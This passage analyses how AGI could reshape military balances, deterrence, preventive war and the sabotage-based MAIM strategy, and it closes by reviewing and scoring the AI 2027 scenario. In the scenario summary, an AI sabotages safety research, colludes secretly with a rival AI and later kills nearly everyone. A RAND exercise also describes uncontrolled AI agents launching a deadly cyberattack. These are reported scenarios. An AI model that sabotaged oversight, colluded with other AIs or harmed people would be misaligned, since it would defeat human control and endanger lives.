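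In the long run, AI may help cyber defenders more than attackers. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could write code with far fewer flaws, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. But armed forces will run old software for years, so attackers could gain the advantage first. The defenders' AI would also be a new target.

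Cyber weapons could also make everyone more cautious. Fearon notes that commanders who suspect an enemy has got into their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, offensive or defensive. The danger would come if one state could clear its own networks of intruders while blinding its rival's forces. Fearon thinks this could greatly strengthen conventional operations for a while, but does not know whether it is realistic.

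### Faster weapons research

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists assumptions behind states' military research, including that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem costs too much and that progress at the frontier needs the best people in the field. AI has already undermined some of these assumptions, which could let a country with plenty of computing power compete with one that has more scientists.

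*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), considers what would happen if AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, and the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life. The example shows how badly procurement plans could fail, but it assumes the tenfold speed-up, and thousands of detectors would still have to be built and placed in the sea.

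Cheaper engineering could shorten that gap. In AI Frontiers, Govind Pimpale argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales.

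These figures support a smaller saving. If AI did all the research and administration for free, 31% to 51% of the companies' costs would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by about 70% to 80%. Part of that drop is plausible, because production includes white-collar work and overpriced parts. Pimpale gives the example of a device used to measure which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But the accounts alone don't show that the whole saving is possible.

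### Large numbers of autonomous systems

ScienceBlog describes an example from the RAND report in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 advanced ones, although each advanced drone destroys nine enemies for every one lost. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

The advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap force has 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the cheap force wins with about 300 drones left. RAND estimates that a Chinese J-20, a modern crewed jet, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. At that ratio, the cheap force would also cost about a third less in total than the advanced force.

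The law assumes that every drone can fire at any enemy throughout the battle. If drones could fight only one at a time, a force's strength would be proportional to its numbers, not to their square, and the advanced force would win easily, by 2,700 to 950. Having many drones therefore helps most when a side can coordinate them well, and AI might improve that coordination.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. But a drone that someone flies remotely becomes useless when its radio link is jammed, and people were still flying most drones this way when Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, visited Ukraine in 2024 (*Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A drone that can finish its mission alone doesn't have this weakness, so better AI could bring a large military gain from hardware that armies already know how to build.

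The country that leads in AI might not benefit most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that many states depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone parts. A one-year American lead in AI could add little military power if the United States needed three years to replace those parts. Large numbers of drones may also favour defenders. Fearon points out that attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, which exposes them to the other side's drones.

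### Intelligence and planning

Better analysis can arrive quickly, because states already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than people can study, and it is hard for a rival to see. Pruet and colleagues describe how an advantage in planning could also appear suddenly. For example, a supply route might look attractive but lead to disaster ten decisions later. A side whose AI can plan eleven decisions ahead can set traps like this, and an opponent whose AI can plan only nine ahead cannot avoid them.

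Opponents can protect themselves by being unpredictable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence will sometimes lose to an adversary that randomizes its strategy. If a general chooses one of ten routes by secretly rolling a ten-sided die, an enemy that can guard only one route will guess right a tenth of the time, however good its AI. The enemy can do better only by watching the troops move or guarding more routes.

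AI can also help the side that is hiding. The RAND report describes "fog of war machines", systems that coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an enemy's analysis. The report also argues that no computer can analyse information that sensors never collected. Its other argument is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is always fast. This argument is weaker, because delivery companies find good answers to NP-hard routing problems every day.

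### Threatening submarines, launchers and command systems at once

Nuclear weapons limit what any of these advantages could achieve. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they still can't make it give up things it cares about deeply, because it has a second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side with the weaker army can still win if it cares more about the outcome.

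*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said a state could do this by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the command systems that order their launch, or shooting down the missiles that survived an attack.

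Missile submarines are the hardest to find. Radar can't penetrate seawater, the ocean is noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes. But a country searching for submarines would still need sensors across a vast area, some of it near hostile coasts, and the other side could use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

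Pimpale is more optimistic about finding them, because cheaper engineering could make large numbers of satellites and underwater drones affordable. If research went ten times faster, as in OpenAI's example, two decades of progress could also happen in two years. But such a search network would take years to build, and rivals would notice it being built.

Mobile launchers, which China and Russia mount on trucks, look more vulnerable. Spotting a truck in satellite images is the kind of pattern recognition that AI does well, and even a rough location would greatly reduce the area an attacker had to hit. Lalwani points out that the defences are cheap. A country can put netting over roads, build dummy trucks and move the real ones under cloud or at night.

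Winter-Levy is least certain about command systems. The American system has more than 150 parts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, so finding them would not be enough to destroy them. A cyberattack might delay orders long enough for other attacks to succeed. But some states have prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically.

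An attacker would have to succeed against all of these targets almost simultaneously. For a rival with six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, the chance of destroying everything looks like this if each attack succeeds or fails independently:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 11 |
| 99% | 34% | 1 |
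| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even the last row leaves a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. In practice, failures would be correlated, because one wrong assumption about decoys could let dozens of launchers survive. Nobody could discover the mistake beforehand, because a full rehearsal is impossible. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

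Missile defence could stop a few surviving missiles, and Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of the interceptor that stops it from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he predicts only a tenfold one, which would make the two weapons cost the same. Decoys would still be cheaper than either. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb carried by a ship or an underwater drone, and Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon.

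AI might shift the nuclear balance even without enabling a disarming strike. The best argument for this concerns damage limitation, a longstanding aim of American policy, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer hit American cities. Many academics object that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. But if AI could reliably reduce a possible retaliation from 300 weapons to five, some leaders would take larger risks in a crisis, and their rivals would know it.

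Speed could also overturn the sceptics' case. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that there would be dangerous periods if AI produced military advantages faster than rivals could adapt. The Cold War offers a partial precedent, since the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well between the 1960s and 1980s, but never well enough for a disarming strike. The worst case is an AI that suddenly finds far more in data a state already has. The state would need no new sensors, so its rival might not realise that it had to respond.

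RAND's publications have leaned towards the view that AI would endanger deterrence mainly by affecting what leaders believe and what risks they take. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) summarises a RAND paper in which Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that the main danger was AI encouraging people to take potentially apocalyptic risks. In a 2025 chapter that RAND helped to commission, Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable against well-prepared forces. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller advised the United States to build resilience against fast-changing AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes.

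A disarming strike on Russia or the United States within seven years of AGI looks unlikely, because the attacker would need a large, visible military build-up while the defender could respond with cheap countermeasures. The chance would be higher against a smaller arsenal, or if AI sped up research enough to put one country several years ahead within a few months.

An abrupt shift in military power is more likely against a state without nuclear weapons, or in a conflict over territory that a nuclear power would not risk its survival to keep. Fearon's example is China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The same AI could be decisive in one conflict and nearly useless in another, so a forecast of military change should name the rival and what is at stake.

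### What happened after earlier military inventions

Nuclear weapons, which hugely increased explosive power, are the best precedent for a sudden change. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years later. The American monopoly lasted four years, but the country had only about ten bombs in 1946, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders also thought the public would not accept a surprise nuclear attack. Even this case might therefore not meet the military claim's requirement of a lead long enough to exploit.

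Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had an even shorter-lived effect. According to the RAND report, it was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. The Allies had at least three times as many Mustangs, which was enough to cancel that advantage under Lanchester's square law.

The country that invents a military technology can also fall behind in using it, as Britain did with aircraft carriers. It built the first ones during the First World War, but by 1942 the United States and Japan were much better at fighting with them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose work Mitre cites, argues that the ability to adopt a military technology matters more than inventing it first. Ding's research on past technological revolutions supports this view.

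This evidence is strong for systemic shifts and for autonomous forces, which need new factories, training and habits. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it. The historical evidence is much weaker for cyber operations, where a small team could use a new capability before the rest of the armed forces had changed. It also comes from technologies that could not help with their own adoption. AGI could write training manuals, redesign the supply chain and test new doctrine in simulations, but it could not make generals accept the results or legislatures close shipyards made unnecessary by the new doctrine.

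## Working out how rival states would react

A government that expects AGI to make a rival much stronger may act long before that rival has built any new weapon. Political scientists call a war preventive if a state fights now because it expects to do worse by fighting later, and pre-emptive if it attacks because it believes the other side is about to strike. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation leading to a disastrous war.

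Rival states' reactions depend more on their leaders' expectations than on the technology itself. Mueller points out that leaders who fear AGI will make a disarming nuclear strike reliable could attack, even though Fearon may be right that it won't.

### Why a weakening state might fight

Suppose two states divide something worth 100 points a year, such as influence over a region. The weakening state has a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year, once its rival has AGI. The winner takes everything for both years, and each side loses 15 points by fighting.

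If the weakening state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 points. If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the full 100 points this year. Next year the rival will concede only what the weakened state could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 points. Waiting is therefore worth at most 105 points, so the state fights now.

Both sides would do better with a deal that gave the weakening state 135 of the 200 points. The rival would get 65, compared with the 45 it can expect from a war. But the weakening state can collect at most 100 of its 135 points this year. The rival would have to hand over the other 35 next year, when it would be strong enough to break its promise. Fearon set out this commitment problem in 1995, and in 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed that several explanations of war depend on large, rapid shifts in power.

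A gradual shift is much less dangerous. If the chance of victory fell only from 70% to 60%, the weakening state could still get 45 points next year, so waiting would be worth up to 145. Greater losses from war also favour peace. If each side lost 60 points by fighting, war now would leave the weakening state with only 80, and the rival could easily offer more. Nuclear weapons would make the losses far greater, so a preventive attack would more probably be something that risks smaller losses and is easier to deny, such as a cyberattack on the rival's AI project.

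The leading state can also have a motive to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers states that might fight either to secure AGI's advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival.

### How uncertain dates change the motive

In the example, the weakening state knows that AGI will arrive next year. Doubt about the date weakens the motive for war. Suppose AGI might not arrive next year, and that without it the chance of victory would stay at 70%, so the state could still get 55 points by waiting. With these numbers, fighting now is better only if the chance of AGI arriving next year is above 60%.

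A weakening state has more reason to attack early if it doubts that it would get any warning of a rival's AGI. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving next year, and the state has a 50% chance of detecting it early enough to fight at today's odds. The risk of AGI arriving without that warning is 40%, which is low enough for the state to wait. If secrecy cut the chance of detection to 10%, that risk would rise to 72%, and the state would attack now.

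The 60% threshold depends on invented numbers, but the evidence that came out in November 2026 points to greater danger. Prominent forecasters moved their AGI dates much earlier, which gives a foreign government more reason to think that AGI is close. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which leaves that government with no good way to check.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance

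*Superintelligence Strategy* is the best-known attempt to build a stable peace on these fears. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before letting that rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If every government expects this, in their view, none should try to gain dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

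Under MAIM, a state would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down. MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to take revenge after an attack.

The most serious practical objection is that AI progress is hard to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might make the opposite mistake and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence.

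False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of bidding for dominance in a given year. If intelligence agencies detected 80% of real bids and raised a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, only about 30% of their alarms would be real.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI altogether, finds the argument about inspections circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a state needs to see a rival's progress before it can credibly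 threaten to punish it. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility would be dangerous without MAIM too, but this doesn't show that threats would deter anyone.

Another objection is that a state could protect its project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggest that developers could spread training over many sites, hide it underground or rebuild after an attack. MIRI adds that a developer can restore a corrupted model from a saved copy. It also says that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

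Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Other states could also block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is a good reply for now because leading projects depend on a few enormous sites. It would be much weaker by 2041 if developers learned to train the best models on computers spread across many places.

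Critics also doubt that anyone can say which AI projects would justify an attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy. MIRI objects that a company could approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic, for example, is steadily automating its research, and it is not obvious whether a rival should react when AI does 10%, 50% or 90% of the work.

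In response, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "devastating", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is not very convincing, because a blackout is sudden and everyone would notice it, while automation increases gradually inside a company.

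Even a clear, visible red line might not deter a determined state. Three RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that stops its project voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. A state that saw even a 20% chance of finishing despite the attacks would therefore have little reason to stop. To change its mind, a rival would have to threaten more than the project, which makes a wider war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur instead.

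Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threats would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend money and time on protection. This defends the more modest claim that sabotage would slow a race. MIRI's analyst reports a similar result from tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly, though a few exercises are weak evidence. Slowing the leader could be enough to prevent dominance. If China were six months behind, a seven-month delay to the American project would put China ahead, unless the United States delayed China's project in return.

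### Reassurance and restraint

Mueller lists protection, punishment and reassurance as ways to discourage attacks on AI projects, and warns that they can work against one another. For example, hardening a data centre makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes the owner look readier to seek dominance. He favours measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better methods for tracing attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

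Shared dangers might also make restraint worthwhile. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that growing risks of misuse, loss of control or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

For example, suppose each state gets 50 points if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 80 and leaves its rival with 10, and if both race, each gets 40. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But if any race, even by one state, had a 40% chance of a catastrophe that left both with nothing, racing alone would be worth only 48 points on average, and a state that trusted its rival would hold back. A state that expected its rival to race would still race, because racing would be worth 24 points on average and holding back only 6. Shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible,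 but each state still needs a way to check what the other is doing.

Limits on AI are especially hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, explain that civilian and military AI are often the same system, so inspectors would have to look at commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military systems to carry distinct hardware or markings.

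### Before or after AGI

In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states will not know what their rivals can do or intend to do. She prefers fast progress that other governments can observe, and thinks AGI could later help leaders foresee how a rival will interpret their actions. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union.

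That precedent only partly supports her. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by 1949, 13 years before the Cuban missile crisis.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies once held back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another and escalate before people can intervene. This danger would grow after armies adopted advanced AI, so the risky period would continue after AGI arrived.

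Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the scale of computing, while Brundage expects competition to make companies and states less careful. They disagree less than they seem to, because both worry about progress that is fast while much of the evidence about it is secret, as has been the case in 2026. In the two-period example, that combination is also the most likely to lead to an attack.

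### RAND's exercises and scenarios

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND "Day After AGI" exercise that tested how American officials might respond to an AI crisis. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former senior American officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's national security team for two hours.

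The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
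|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Uncontrolled AI | Lock down networks quickly | Essential partner |

The United States could not easily mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible could have been disastrous. The players wanted a way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly, stronger infrastructure with backup communications, and a plan written before any crisis. They also identified steps that would help no matter who was responsible, including isolating compromised data centres and protecting military command networks.

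Four runs of one scenario cannot show how likely such a crisis is or what a real president would do, but they do reveal a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who sabotaged a project, because the risk of losing a project deters a state either way. But a government that has been attacked still has to decide how to respond, and some of the possible responses in the exercise led towards war with a country that had done nothing.

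In RAND's longer-range study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight possible worlds, which differ in how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others trailing. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

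These eight scenarios are more useful for asking how states would try to avoid the outcomes they fear than for forecasting, and they can't be assumed to be equally likely. China would have the most reason to sabotage American projects if it expected "The New '90s", the scenario that many American officials would like best.

### The American lead

The size of the American lead affects how strong the motive for prevention is. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind in 2025, and its best public models are still some months behind in December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, led all models with freely downloadable weights on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models may understate the lead.

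If AI progress speeds up, a country that stays the same number of months behind the leader can still fall further behind in ability. If time horizons double every seven months, a country six months behind has models whose horizon is about 55% as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, the figure is 31%. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument about automated research, which they think could let one side turn a lead of a few months into sole possession of superintelligence. An article in Lawfare argues that a lead would matter much less, because rivals have usually copied new weapons quickly and can copy software even faster. A rival that stole the leader's model weights could close the gap almost overnight.

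China is further behind in computing capacity. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips are less energy-efficient.

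American export controls on advanced chips help keep the gap open, though companies have found ways around them. Brundage cites a 2025 news report that Chinese engineers had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to use chips there. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to use local chips. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial customer traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, although running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

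Like a preventive attack, export controls weaken a rival before it becomes dangerous, but they are much less drastic. They could also make China's leaders more afraid of falling permanently behind. Mueller cautions against assuming that those leaders want to stop American progress at all. They might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to use faster.

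### What governments did in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerns who controls a leading company's AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

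The dispute is evidence that the American government wants unrestricted military use of AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that a country can automatically use a lead held by one of its companies. Mueller suggested in 2025 that Chinese leaders might question Washington's ability to control AGI built by an American company, and the dispute gives them some grounds to do so. If they conclude that the American military could not quickly use Anthropic's most capable systems, they have less reason to fear an abrupt military change.

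Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The bill has not become law. If it did, it would bind only the United States, and other governments might not trust it to last.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business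 Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could at least bring the two main rivals into the same negotiation. Independent checks would most reduce the motive for a preventive attack, provided that inspectors could examine unreleased models and the computing power behind them. A promise to keep humans in control would reduce it much less, because a country could keep that promise and still use AGI to dominate its rivals.

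## Describing the world year by year and scoring the description

A forecast made only of dates and probabilities leaves out how one event would lead to the next. A scenario has to include those links, so readers can point to any they doubt. But each added detail makes the scenario more convincing, even though it also makes it less likely to come true in full.

The best-known scenario of an abrupt arrival is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025.

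### Writing a scenario that others can check

The team began with mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. In the first ending, the United States and China keep racing. The team later added one in which the leading company slows down. Lifland told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending that did not rely on learning to control the AI within two or three months, but had trouble finding one with believable politics.

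The team tried to make the story match its best guess on the main points: the timing, the growing role of government, and AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Much of the rest is illustrative, such as the AI's particular set of goals, which Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

Choosing the most likely event at every step can also make a story too calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any month is that none happens, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few drastic events.

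Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put many of their scenario's checkable claims in footnotes. In one, they predicted that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%. In another, they predicted that yearly spending on data centres would double to $400 billion.

Their example suggests some rules for anyone writing a scenario:

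1. Write in short periods, starting from the present.
2. Give each period a few numbers that somebody else will publish.
3. State the cause of each major event, so that readers know what else fails if the cause does.
4. Put probabilities on the main claims and label the rest as illustration.
5. Decide in advance how to score the numbers and how much weight each will get.

### From better coding to a robot economy

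The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Most of the change happens where the public can't see it.

| Date | Inside OpenBrain | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster | Coding agents that need careful management |
| Late 2026 | AI roughly doubles the pace | Shares up 30% in a year, turmoil for junior programmers, a protest by 10,000 people |
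| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human coders, and the pace is four times normal | Very little, since the model stays secret |
| July 2027 | The pace is at least ten times normal | OpenBrain announces AGI and sells a cheap remote worker |
| September 2027 | The pace is fifty times normal, and tests suggest the AI is sabotaging safety research | A historic stock market boom |
| October 2027 | Officials join a committee overseeing the company | A leaked memo about the sabotage |
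| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Fast growth and impressive new apps |
| End of 2028 | AI controls nearly all the company's computing | Special economic zones making a million robots a month |

China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, which keeps DeepCent within a few months of the lead. Because DeepCent is so close, the committee votes six to four to keep using an AI it has reason to distrust. In the racing ending, the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, though nobody there could be confident it would.

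The least certain technical step comes between March and September 2027. In March the AI does the work of 50,000 of the best coders at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 1.5 million people. Research goes only four times as fast because other resources, including computing power for experiments, are limited. By September there are 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million people, and research goes 50 times as fast. The research speed-up has therefore grown more than twelvefold while labour has grown tenfold, even though computing power for experiments is still short.

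Better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, has to make up the difference. METR's November 2026 results were weakest on this kind of open-ended work, so nothing yet confirms this step. The team thought AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the story, so a year of the story's progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

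### Living in the abrupt world

OpenBrain's researchers find the change exhausting. By June 2027 they wake each morning to another week's worth of progress, and when they suggest an idea, the AI often replies with a report showing that it tested the idea three weeks earlier. They work in shifts because they expect these to be the last months when their labour matters.

Other workers notice later. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers in mid-2027, while consultants who can fit AI into a business do very well. In 2028 many people lose their jobs, but generous government payments soften the loss. Some take highly paid work building factories, following an AI's instructions on their phones or glasses.

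The scenario gives quantities of power and chips but few prices. At the end of 2026, AI uses 33 gigawatts in the United States, or 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 20% by the end of 2029. Power stations take years to build, so electricity near data centres would probably become much more expensive, as would chips, transformers and electricians' time. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on computing in 2026 and earns $35 billion, so it depends on investors who expect it to earn much more.

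The White House spends most of 2027 catching up. By August it has plans to seize other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. It has also asked the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. Procurement rules delay the armed forces' use of AI in 2026, but by 2029 the United States and China both have insect-sized drones and new missile interceptors.

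Those weapons arrive within about two years of superintelligence, much sooner than the five to fourteen years estimated earlier for weapons based on new research. AI Futures Project gets this speed by assuming that both governments waive their rules, convert existing factories as they did in the Second World War, and let superintelligent AI manage the work. The team notes that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a robot economy might copy itself as quickly. This is weak evidence, because the factory's steel, chips and parts come from thousands of suppliers, which a robot economy would also have to reproduce.

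Even a robot economy that doubled every year might take a while to show up in growth figures. Suppose it began at 1% of the rest of the world's output and the rest did not grow. Total output would rise by 1% in the first year, 7% in the fourth and 24% in the sixth. In the scenario, growth is "stratospheric" by mid-2028, which requires the robot economy to start much larger or double much faster.

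### How fast reality is following the story

The team scores its scenario by comparing how far events have moved through the story with how much time has passed:

pace = months of the story covered ÷ months since publication

In the story, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at about a third of the story's pace.

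AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from February, put the overall pace at roughly 65%. Some of the results were:

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | Set as 100% pace | 104% pace |
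| Leading American company's advantage over the next | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on the weighting. The team averaged categories such as revenue and computing, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power. The time-horizon result also has a second possible value, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Measured against the faster line on that graph, the pace was 66%.

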